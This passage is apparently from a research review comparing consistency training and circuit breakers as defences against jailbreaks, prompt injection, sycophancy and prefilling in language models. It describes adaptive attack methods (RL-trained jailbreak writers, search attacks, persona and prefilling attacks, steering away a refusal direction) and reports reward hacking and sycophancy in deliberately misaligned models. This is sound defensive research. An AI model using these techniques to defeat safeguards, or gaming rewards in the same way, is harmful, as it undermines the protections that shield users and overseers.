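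Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. Rate matching generates many answers to a question with and without the user's suggested answer, and compares how often the model gives that answer. If the rates are 40% with the suggestion and 5% without it, reinforcement learning penalises answers that follow the suggestion and rewards those that do not, until the two rates are equal. With Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching worked about as well as BCT on five kinds of misleading prompt that were not in the training data. With gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, rate matching reduced the average effect of the misleading text and BCT did not.

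Imran and colleagues also found that models trained to copy whole answers were less likely than before to say when they had followed a misleading cue. The stored answer comes from a clean prompt, so it never mentions the misleading text. BCT therefore penalises every mention of that text, including in the model's written reasoning. This could weaken jailbreak defence if a developer relies on the model's reasoning to detect attacks. Rate matching mostly avoided the problem because it scores only the final choice.

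### OPCT's results on static jailbreaks

OPCT's wrappers are offline attack data too. Han and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and paired them with PAIR jailbreaks from a public dataset. Some of these jailbreaks did not work on the undefended models, so a second language model wrote new ones until more than 90% of the training requests had one that succeeded. This was a search for attacks, but it ended before training began. All the jailbreaks used role-play or an invented scenario, and none used suffixes or ciphers.

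The test used similar jailbreaks for about 100 other requests. The table gives the static attack success rates:

| Model | No added defence | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 0% | 1% |

Both methods stopped nearly all the attacks, and the differences between them are within the margin of error. In a test of this size, a measured attack success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. An attack counted as successful only if its StrongREJECT score was at least 0.75, rather than the usual 0.5, which lowers all the rates. Han and colleagues base their argument for OPCT on its greater resistance to adaptive attackers and its milder side effects.

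### Side effects of BCT and OPCT

Three tests measured the same models' general ability. GPQA-Diamond has difficult multiple-choice science questions, MATH-500 has math problems, and IFEval measures how well a model follows exact instructions, such as how long an answer should be.

| Model and training | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
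| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, OPCT | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, OPCT | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, original | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, OPCT | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

BCT badly damaged gpt-oss-20b, which scored only 3.5% on GPQA after training. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and the lower score suggests that the model mostly failed to give a usable answer. Its 0% attack success rate is therefore not evidence of a good defence. Han and colleagues report that the trained model refused far too many requests.

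OPCT did much better on gpt-oss-20b, but the title's claim of "minimal capability degradation" is overstated. On Qwen3-8B, OPCT lowered scores by 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500. IFEval scores fell by 8 to 16 points on all three models.

Han and colleagues' training setup for the BCT models may have made the damage worse. They made five to nine passes over only about 100 pairs, with the most passes for gpt-oss-20b. Irpan and colleagues made one pass over around ten times as many pairs, and in their Gemini and Gemma experiments, BCT did little damage to MMLU scores. Repetition is unlikely to be the only cause, though. In the sycophancy experiments, a single pass over more than 12,000 pairs still lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on the three tests by between 15 and 35 points, while OPCT lowered them by at most about 7.

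Another possible cause is the format of the training answers. In the sycophancy experiments, some of the stored answers for gpt-oss-20b lacked the reasoning that normally comes first. Training on these answers taught the model to skip its reasoning, and the model collapsed until Han and colleagues removed those examples. They do not say whether anything similar happened in the jailbreak experiments.

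### Training cost

BCT needs very little computation. Han and colleagues trained all three jailbreak-resistant BCT models in about 0.3 hours on one H200 GPU. OPCT took about 16 hours for three models, more than 50 times as long, because the student has to keep writing new answers. The Qwen3-8B student wrote eight answers to each prompt in each of 12 passes through the data, or about 9,600 answers for 100 prompts.

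Even OPCT seems to use little compute compared with R2D2, which took 128 GPU-hours for one 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison is rough because OPCT ran partly on a cloud training service, and its hours do not reflect how many processors the service used. The service charged about $2 for the three models, not counting the time on the H200, while CAT cost an estimated $20 for one model.

Finding the training jailbreaks takes extra compute, but the developer does it only once per model. Neither method increases the compute needed to answer users. In terms of compute alone, consistency training is therefore at least competitive with the less compute-intensive forms of adversarial training. Because BCT takes little compute, developers can also use more varied wrappers and more harmless examples.

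### Dependence on good behaviour and good wrappers

Consistency training cannot make a model safer on wrapped prompts than it is on clean ones. If the original model answers a harmful request when someone asks plainly, BCT's filter discards that request, so the model isn't trained on it. Without the filter, BCT would train the model to give the harmful answer to the wrapped prompt too. OPCT has the same limit, since the average δ is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

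Even rare failures on clean prompts can matter. After repeated attempts, Llama 2 7B complied with about half of the plain harmful requests. A student that perfectly matched such a teacher would fail just as often on wrapped prompts.

Someone also has to supply the wrappers, each paired with a clean prompt that asks for the same thing. Making these pairs is easy when the wrapper is a role-play frame around a request, but harder when the misleading feature is part of every prompt. For example, Chua and colleagues could not use BCT to correct a model's preference for answers in a certain position, because a list of options always has some order. Jailbreaks that build up a harmful request over a long conversation could pose a similar problem, since no single message contains the plain request.

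### Spreading the wrong behaviour

The training objective does not distinguish good behaviour from bad. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on models deliberately trained to misbehave. BCT cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in a task instead of doing it properly, by 48.5 percentage points on average. But it raised sycophancy by 10 points in models trained to be sycophantic. This increase varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance, although most of the other consistency methods they tested also increased sycophancy.

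This is compatible with the earlier successes against sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that Irpan's team started with ordinary models whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, so training reinforced the sycophancy. They suggest that consistency training tends to suppress bad behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and to strengthen behaviour that is stable.

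A desirable behaviour can also spread to situations where it does harm. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers, which otherwise makes its replies increasingly distressed. The training worked, but the model's attack success rate on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. They believe it had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

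Consistency training can also improve behaviours it doesn't target. BCT on jailbreaks did not make the same model more resistant to ClearHarm jailbreaks, but it cut the effect of users' wrong suggestions by 58% and made the model less likely to comply when an attacker wrote the beginning of its answer. Developers therefore have to test more than the targeted behaviour, and to repeat jailbreak and over-refusal tests even after training unrelated to harmful requests.

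## Training the model's internal activations instead of its answers

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced alongside their BCT experiments, trains the vectors a model computes while it processes a wrapped prompt, whereas BCT and OPCT train what it writes afterwards. If the model processes the end of a wrapped prompt as it would the end of the clean one, it should begin its answer the same way. ACT therefore needs pairs of clean and wrapped prompts but no written answers.

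### Activation patching

Before training, Irpan and colleagues used a technique called activation patching to check whether clean activations would improve the model's answers. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They recorded the model's clean activations on each question without the suggestion, then used them to replace its activations on the version with the suggestion, at every layer and every position in the prompt. The model then wrote its answer without further patching.

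With patching, the model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without it. The other 14% may be mostly ordinary mistakes. The model answers 61% of these questions correctly without a suggestion, so if its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it would pick any particular one 13% of the time. Patching therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the suggestion's effect. Patching only the 20th layer raised the rate to just 65%, which suggests that the misleading text influences the answer through many layers.

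Patching can't serve as a defence, because the developer would need a clean version of every prompt an attacker sends. ACT instead trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself.

### The ACT loss

ACT reduces the average, over token positions t and layers l, of

‖a(wrapped)[t, l] − a₀(clean)[t, l]‖²

Here a(wrapped)[t, l] is the activation vector that the model being trained computes for the wrapped prompt, and a₀(clean)[t, l] is the vector that the original model computed for the clean prompt. The loss is the squared distance between the two. The clean activations stay fixed, so training moves the wrapped activations towards them. Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but unlike ACT, it has to search for a damaging change to them at each step.

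The loss covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Suppose the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2?" and the wrapped one is "I think it's 5, but what is 2 + 2?" The question appears in both, but its activations differ because a language model computes each token's activations from that token and everything before it. The words "I think it's 5" have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the loss leaves them out. When Irpan and colleagues tried training on all positions, the model's behaviour became unstable.

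When a jailbreak adds text after the request, the original and jailbreak prompts share a much shorter ending, sometimes only the formatting that closes the user's message. Irpan and colleagues expected this to weaken ACT, but ACT still reduced the success of such jailbreaks.

Even when the activations match over the prompt's ending, the model can still draw on the wrapper's tokens while it writes. This may be one reason ACT achieved less than patching. Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested answer 64% of the time after ACT, compared with 86% with patching.

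### Results on Gemma and Gemini

ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Gemma 3 27B, for example, avoided users' wrong suggestions 67.8% of the time before training, 80.1% after ACT and 79.5% after BCT. BCT was much more effective against jailbreaks. Each cell gives the average attack success rate on two static tests, then the share of harmless requests answered, as in the earlier comparison of BCT with other fine-tuning methods.

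| Model | No added defence | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% / 82.5% | 19.4% / 81.6% | 9.5% / 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% / 83.9% | 19.1% / 85.4% | 10.5% / 81.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% / 93.8% | 57.8% / 94.8% | 27.0% / 89.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% / 95.1% | 47.5% / 97.1% | 14.7% / 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% / 93.8% | 38.1% / 88.3% | 5.7% / 75.5% |

ACT caused less over-refusal than BCT on every model, and three of the models answered slightly more harmless requests than before. But it left Gemini vulnerable to more than a third of the jailbreaks. It also worked far better on the Gemma 2 models than on the newer ones, and Irpan and colleagues do not explain why. They suggest that models trained with ACT rarely mistake harmless requests for harmful ones, but miss many harmful requests.

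BCT made Gemini give short, direct refusals. After ACT, Gemini explained its refusals more often, and sometimes it kept playing the character that a jailbreak had asked for while withholding the harmful information.

Training Gemini with the BCT and ACT losses together gave an attack success rate of 6.6% and an answer rate of 75.7%, almost the same as BCT alone. The ACT loss had a very small weight, so nearly all of the training's effect may have come from BCT.

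BCT and ACT change a model in different ways. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses in each run while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. During BCT, the distance between activations on wrapped and clean prompts rose even as the model's answers became more consistent. During ACT, that distance fell, but the BCT loss barely changed. A model can therefore learn to answer a wrapped prompt as it would the clean one without its activations on the two prompts becoming more similar.

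### Six shared tokens in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their thinking, often at great length, before they answer, and BCT has to train on all of this text. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell) compares the two methods on five such models.

The training jailbreaks came from PAIR or a similar process. PAIR rewrites the entire request, so the clean and wrapped prompts shared only about six tokens at the end. These tokens belong to the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks where the user's message stops and the model's turn begins. For reasoning models, they include the tokens that open the reasoning. ACT trained only the activations at these positions.

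Six formatting tokens are enough, probably because the model computes their activations after reading the whole request and just before it starts to write. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes an experiment that found a harmfulness signal at the request itself and a separate refusal signal at the token just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. If this is typical, the formatting tokens are a good place to restore the refusal.

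The computation for one pass of ACT doesn't depend on the length of the reasoning, because the developer computes the clean activations once and each training step then processes only the wrapped prompt. BCT also trains on answers, which Shah and colleagues generated at up to 8,192 tokens, including reasoning. But ACT made up to 70 passes through the data, while BCT usually made four to six. With 70 passes for ACT and five for BCT, ACT processes fewer training tokens only if the prompt and answer together are more than 14 times as long as the prompt alone. Answers with long reasoning can easily meet this condition, but short refusals may not.

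Both methods used about 100 harmful requests from HarmBench for training, along with 100 harmless instructions that helped preserve normal behaviour. The table gives the static attack success rate on 98 other HarmBench requests, each paired with one ready-made jailbreak.

| Model | No added defence | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% |
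| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

In Shah and colleagues' figures, BCT does slightly better than ACT on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning, although they write that ACT's remaining attack success rates are uniformly lower than BCT's. Those two differences are small enough to be chance, but ACT's advantage on the two Qwen3 models is much too large to be chance.

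ACT reduced general ability more, lowering MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for BCT. Shah and colleagues did not measure how often the trained models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so some of ACT's low attack success rates could come from over-refusal.

This objection applies less to the tests on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model is processing. The clean behaviour in these tests is to carry out the user's task, so the training data does not teach refusal. On Qwen3-8B, ACT cut the success rate of hidden instructions on three benchmarks from 45–74% to less than 3% on each. The model's accuracy on the tasks in one of the benchmarks fell only slightly, from 81.2% to 80.4%. GPT-OSS-20B was harder to protect. Hidden instructions still succeeded 22% to 39% of the time after ACT, and BCT did better on all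 three benchmarks.

### A direction that controls refusal

Earlier work may explain what ACT changes. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a chat model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. Removing this direction from the activations at every layer and position largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

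Shah and colleagues looked for a similar direction in models trained with ACT. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations at the shared template tokens, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a vector d. While the original model was answering jailbreaks, they added αd to its activations, where α sets the strength. They also subtracted αd from the activations of the ACT-trained model. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

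| α | Original model plus αd: jailbreaks refused | ACT model minus αd: jailbreaks refused | Original model plus αd: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 94.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 58.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 1.2% | 20.7% |

At α = 10, the two models nearly swapped behaviour, so most of ACT's protection on this model amounts to a shift along one direction. Anyone who has the weights of both models can therefore easily remove the defence.

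The result was clear only on the two Qwen3 models. Even there, steering the smaller model strongly enough to restore refusal also made it refuse 56% of harmless requests. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, adding the direction raised refusals of jailbreaks from 7% to 34%, but subtracting it did not undo ACT. The results for Phi-4-reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B were also partial, because strong steering left many answers empty or unusable.

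Treating refusal as a single direction is probably a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) measured 11 kinds of refusal and found that they have distinct directions. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

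### Replacing the model's reasoning

Because ACT trains the model's activations from before its reasoning begins, a trained model might refuse even if its reasoning went wrong. Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing the trained models' reasoning with reasoning that had led the original model to answer a jailbreak. The trained models then wrote only the final answer.

Models trained with ACT refused at least 98% of the time on all five architectures, while most of the models trained with BCT often followed the inserted reasoning. BCT had trained them to refuse after safe reasoning, so they had little training in refusing after any other kind.

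Qwen3-8B also withstood harder versions of the test after ACT. When it could continue the inserted reasoning, it kept planning to comply for 342 more tokens on average before changing course, and it refused in 95% of cases. When Shah and colleagues also inserted the first sentence of a harmful answer, it refused all 82 requests. They counted refusals with a simple automatic rule. A model prone to over-refusal would also do well on these tests, so the missing over-refusal test matters here too.

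### Why the two comparisons disagree

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT worked clearly better than activation training against jailbreaks, while Shah and colleagues mostly found the opposite. One likely cause of the disagreement is the kind of model tested. Irpan's team tested Gemini with its reasoning turned off, so BCT had to teach only a short refusal. In a reasoning model, BCT's training is spread over a long chain of reasoning, and the answer depends on the model reasoning as it was trained to.

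The wrappers also differed. Irpan's team used several kinds of jailbreak, including some that appeared only in the test, while Shah's team trained and tested on one style of rewriting. Neither experiment rules out the possibility that ACT generalises well within a style but poorly across styles.

The training settings also favoured ACT more in the later study. Shah and colleagues tuned several ACT settings separately for each model, aiming for the largest change that kept the model's writing stable, but used nearly the same BCT recipe throughout. They chose each model's final version by its loss on ten held-out requests, whereas Irpan and colleagues chose the version that best balanced safety and helpfulness. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because Irpan's team had trouble getting large safety gains from ACT on Gemini at any setting they tried.

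No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Gautam and colleagues do not provide a usable third comparison, because they report jailbreak results for ACT in one table and state in another that they did not test ACT on jailbreaks.

### Matching MLP states or attention

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention decides how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each token separately. ACT matches the combined result. Gautam and colleagues developed two variants that each match one part:

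- MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches the values inside the MLP. For each shared token, the loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the clean and wrapped vectors, which is zero when they point the same way. The MLP's own weights stay fixed, so the model has to learn to pass it different information.
- Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches the attention weights, which form a probability distribution over earlier tokens. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions P and Q by comparing each with their average M. It equals ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), and it stays finite even when one distribution gives zero weight to a token that the other uses.

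All three internal methods greatly reduced sycophancy. Averaged over five models, AttCT cut the effect of users' wrong suggestions by 98%, ACT by 96% and MLPCT by 81%. BCT cut it by only 22%, far below the 86% that Chua and colleagues achieved with BCT on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so this may not have been a fair test of the method.

Jailbreaks were harder to prevent, and BCT and MLPCT had little effect on average. AttCT lowered Gemma 3 27B's attack success rate on ClearHarm from 49% to 24%, but it can evidently damage a model that is already robust, since it raised Qwen3-4B's rate from 6% to 27%. Qwen3-4B already refused almost everything, so the filter for useful training pairs left only 65 of 400 requests.

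Gautam and colleagues also used sycophancy prompts to examine what each method had changed in Gemma 3 4B. The changes from ACT, MLPCT and AttCT pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.79 in a middle layer. BCT's change was unrelated to these in that layer and partly opposed to them in a deeper one. This supports the conclusion that Irpan and colleagues drew from their loss curves. On questions that only the trained models got right, copying one layer's activations from the ACT model into the original model made it answer 78% correctly.

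### Four other threats

The internal methods work only if the wrapped prompt has a suitable clean counterpart. Gautam and colleagues tested this limitation on four more threats. The table below shows results for three of them on Gemma models with 27 billion parameters.

The first threat is a persona attack, where the prompt lists innocent facts about a figure such as a dictator until the model answers as that person. The second is prefilling, where the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. The third is the distress that Gemma models express after repeated rejection.

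| Measure | No training | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful personas adopted after 32 facts | 93% | 0% | 39% | 49% | 0% |
| Extra compliance caused by prefilling | 36% | 0% | 80% | 36% | No figure for MLPCT alone |
| Conversations showing high distress at the 20th turn | 62% | 0% | 90% | 85% | 89% |

MLPCT stopped the persona attack but also gave worse answers when the facts described harmless people. BCT had no such side effect.

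The method fails on prefilling because the attacker's text comes after the prompt. Tokens can't draw on later ones, so the prompt's activations are identical with and without the attack. The loss on these positions is therefore zero from the start, and the model learns nothing from them. Shah and colleagues' ACT models still resisted inserted reasoning because they had been trained on jailbreaks in the prompt, where the activations did differ, and the resulting refusal carried over.

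Distress builds up over a whole conversation, and most of that conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt. In a summary of their work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend the internal methods when a wrapper causes the problem and each affected token has a clean counterpart. They recommend BCT when the problem develops over the course of the response.

The fourth threat comes from inoculation prompting. A developer who has to train on harmful examples adds a prompt describing the bad behaviour, so the model learns to associate the behaviour with that prompt. The model then behaves well without the prompt, but three Llama and Qwen models trained on one such dataset gave misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time when the prompt was added back. BCT reduced that rate to nearly zero with at most 200 training pairs. Gautam and colleagues did not test the internal methods against this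 threat.

### Transfer between threats

Training against one threat sometimes helped with another. MLPCT against sycophancy lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks on Gemma 3 27B from 52% to 34% in a separate test, though it barely affected jailbreaks and made distress worse. BCT on jailbreaks lowered the prefilling success rate by the same amount, and BCT on distress lowered it to 40%. These improvements may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from a shared defence. Ordinary instruction tuning alone raised the model's refusal rate on ClearHarm from 49% to 65%, and the prefilling comparison didn't include a model trained only that way.

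The most striking case of harmful transfer is also uncertain. Gautam and colleagues report that jailbreak success rose from 49% to 87% after BCT on distress, but their appendix gives the same two numbers as the share of harmful prompts refused. If the appendix is right, BCT made the model much safer, while ACT, AttCT and MLPCT made it less safe by lowering refusals to between 34% and 39%.

### Circuit breakers

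ACT trains a model to process a jailbreak as it would the plain request. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead disrupted the activations that produce harmful text. They reasoned that a model has to represent harmful content in order to write it, whichever attack prompted it, so the defence should not depend on knowing the attack.

Training uses two losses. With a₀(x) for the original model's activations on a text x and a(x) for those of the model in training, they are

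rerouting loss = max(0, cos(a₀(x), a(x))), on harmful text

retain loss = ‖a₀(x) − a(x)‖, on harmless text

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the rerouting loss pushes the activations away from their original direction until they are perpendicular to it. The retain loss keeps the model working as before on harmless text. Training begins with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the retain loss until the two count equally.

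Zou and colleagues trained without attacks. An uncensored language model wrote the harmful requests and answers. Because Llama 3 refuses well, they also included harmful answers without the requests, to trigger harmful processing instead of refusal. They did use a fixed set of HarmBench attacks to choose the training settings. Training took 150 steps and 20 minutes on one A100, compared with 128 GPU-hours for R2D2.

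Their comparison with R2D2 is one of the few direct tests of an attack-free method against adversarial training. Both defended models belong to the Mistral 7B family:

| Measure | Original | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR success | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| AutoDAN success | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling success | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
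| Conversation quality (MT-Bench) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |
| Harmless real-world requests refused | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% |

Circuit breakers came close to R2D2 on GCG, the attack R2D2 trains against, and did far better on the other three attacks while reducing the model's usefulness less. But R2D2 is a weak baseline for readable attacks, and Zou and colleagues did not compare circuit breakers with CAT. On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate over ten tests from 38.1% to 3.8%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

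The rerouting loss doesn't specify a replacement response, so a model may produce gibberish where ACT would train it toward its usual refusal. Zou and colleagues suggest that a developer could detect the disrupted activations, stop the answer and show the user a message.

Circuit breakers also depend on coverage, but they need a good sample of harms rather than the good sample of disguises that ACT needs. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest in that category and weaker in distant ones. A developer can probably list the main harms more easily than the disguises that attackers might invent. Even so, circuit breakers may not stop attackers who search more thoroughly. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) concluded that the original tests may have overestimated their robustness to attacks on embeddings.

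## How consistency-trained models hold up against adaptive attackers

In their developers' tests, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of ten attacks on Llama 3 8B to 3.8%. Nasr and colleagues later trained a language model to write jailbreaks and used it to attack circuit breakers, succeeding on 100% of HarmBench requests. Circuit breakers were one of twelve published defences that they broke or badly weakened. The twelve did not include BCT, ACT or OPCT, but researchers later tested all three against smaller attackers of the same kind.

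### Twelve defences under strong attack

Most of the twelve defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that such figures come from old attack prompts, or from general-purpose attacks run on a small budget. They assumed an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computation, and they used four kinds of attack:

- Reinforcement learning: an attacking model writes a prompt, sees the target's answer and a score, and revises the prompt over five rounds. The researchers ran 32 such sessions for each request and trained the attacker on the scores. The attacker had no safety training, and it could read the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
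- Search: Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the most promising prompts from earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries.
- Gradients: the researchers ran GCG, but only against one defence.
- People: more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded. Some of these defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack success |
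|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | 95% or more |
| Instructions added to the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Extra training | Circuit breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Extra training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| Separate filter model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test of the input | Data Sentinel | Every trial |
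| Hidden test of the input | MELON | 95% |

MetaSecAlign is the closest of these to BCT, because it trains a model to carry out the user's task despite an instruction hidden in the data. In the reported results, fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time and the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Half of the successful searches took 37 queries or fewer.

PIGuard did best among the filters, but it also blocked so much legitimate work that Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%.

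The success rate also depended on the underlying model. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%.

Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on plain harmful text, although the researchers group them with defences trained on attacks made in advance. The 100% attack success rate is therefore also evidence against training without attacks.

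The twelve defences did not include a chatbot trained with R2D2, CAT or a similar attack loop. The experiments therefore show that other defences fail, but not that an attack loop would have done better against the same attackers. Data Sentinel's developers did train their detector against an attacker that optimised its inputs, and the new attacks still got past it.

### An attacker trained against each model

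In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each of their ACT and BCT models. For jailbreaks, the attacker was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. It practised on 15 harmful requests from HarmBench as follows:

1. The attacker reads a request and three example jailbreaks, and writes a jailbreak of its own.
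2. The defended model answers, and a StrongREJECT judge scores the answer from 0 to 1.
3. The attacker sees the answer and the score, and revises its prompt. A session lasts up to five rounds, and its reward is the best score in any round.
4. After eight sessions on the same request, training makes the attacker more likely to write what it wrote in the sessions with above-average rewards.

Three passes through the 15 requests gave the attacker about 1,800 attempts. Shah and colleagues then tested it on 85 requests it had not practised on, with 40 attempts at each. They counted a request as broken if any attempt scored at least 0.5. The table gives the share of requests broken:

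| Model | No added defence | ACT, new requests | BCT, new requests | ACT, practised requests | BCT, practised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 31% | 0% | 20% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 31% | 0% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 88% | 30% | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 67% |

Both methods made every model much harder to attack, and ACT did at least as well as BCT throughout. ACT's advantage was largest on Qwen3-8B and Gemma, although Gemma remained easy to attack. As in the static tests, over-refusal could explain some of the low attack success rates.

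The practised requests may be a better guide to real risk, because an attacker can practise on the request they care about. Against Phi-4-reasoning trained with BCT, the attacker succeeded on 10 of the 15 practised requests but only about 5 of the 85 new ones. The rates on practised requests are rough because there are only 15 of them, so even an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of 20%.

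### OPCT and BCT under a similar attacker

OPCT's developers tested their method with nearly the same attacker, but kept the stricter threshold of 0.75 from their static tests. These are the shares of 83 new requests broken within 40 attempts:

| Model | No added defence | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

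The BCT figures come from the appendix of the OPCT paper and differ from those elsewhere in the paper. They give an average attack success rate of 9.6%, while the abstract implies 13% and the results section gives 5%. The appendix is the most useful source because it also gives the number of requests and the margins of error. OPCT's figures are near zero throughout the paper, so it does better than BCT whichever BCT figure is right, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

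The two methods looked almost equal against static jailbreaks, and only the adaptive attacker revealed a difference. The tie on gpt-oss-20b means little, because BCT had badly damaged that model.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* contains a proof that may help to explain the difference. Let r(w) be the probability that a model will eventually refuse if it has already written the words w. Then

r(w) = Σ π(v | w) × r(w + v)

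where the sum runs over possible next tokens v, and π(v | w) is the probability that the model picks v. Whether a model recovers from a compliant opening therefore depends only on what it does after that opening. Training on a fixed refusal measures the model's probabilities only along that refusal. The paper proves that two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from a compliant opening and the other never does.

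Suppose two models each start to comply with 1% of static jailbreaks, but one always goes on to refuse and the other never does. Static attacks then succeed 0% of the time on the first and 1% on the second, a difference that is hard to distinguish in a test of 100 requests. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes both models start to comply 60% of the time, the attack success rate rises to 60% on the second model but stays at 0% on the first. BCT trains on fixed refusals, while OPCT also trains on compliant openings that the model writes itself.

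The proof assumes that a model's behaviour after one opening can vary independently of its behaviour after another. In a real network, the same weights produce both, so learning to refuse from the start may also improve recovery. The proof shows that BCT's training data doesn't guarantee recovery, but not how often a BCT model will fail.

ACT and OPCT can't be reliably ranked from the two papers' results because the papers used different judges, thresholds and training settings. With BCT on Qwen3-8B, attacks succeeded on 31% of new requests in one paper and 12% in the other. Differences in setup could easily outweigh the gap between ACT's 0% and OPCT's 1.2%.

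### Prompt injection

ACT and BCT did much worse against an attacker trained to hide instructions in text. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write a suffix for the data that the target model was processing. An attack succeeded if the target began its answer with a particular word. The attacker trained on 100 tasks, making about 19,200 attempts, and then wrote eight suffixes for each of 108 new tasks.

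The table compares fixed and adaptive attacks on tasks from the same benchmark. The fixed-attack rates are averages over four types of attack, with one attempt each. The adaptive-attack rates are the share of new tasks on which at least one of the eight suffixes worked.

| Model | ACT: fixed | ACT: adaptive | BCT: fixed | BCT: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 63.0% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
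| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 59.3% | 2.5% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 49.5% | 17.8% | 42.6% |
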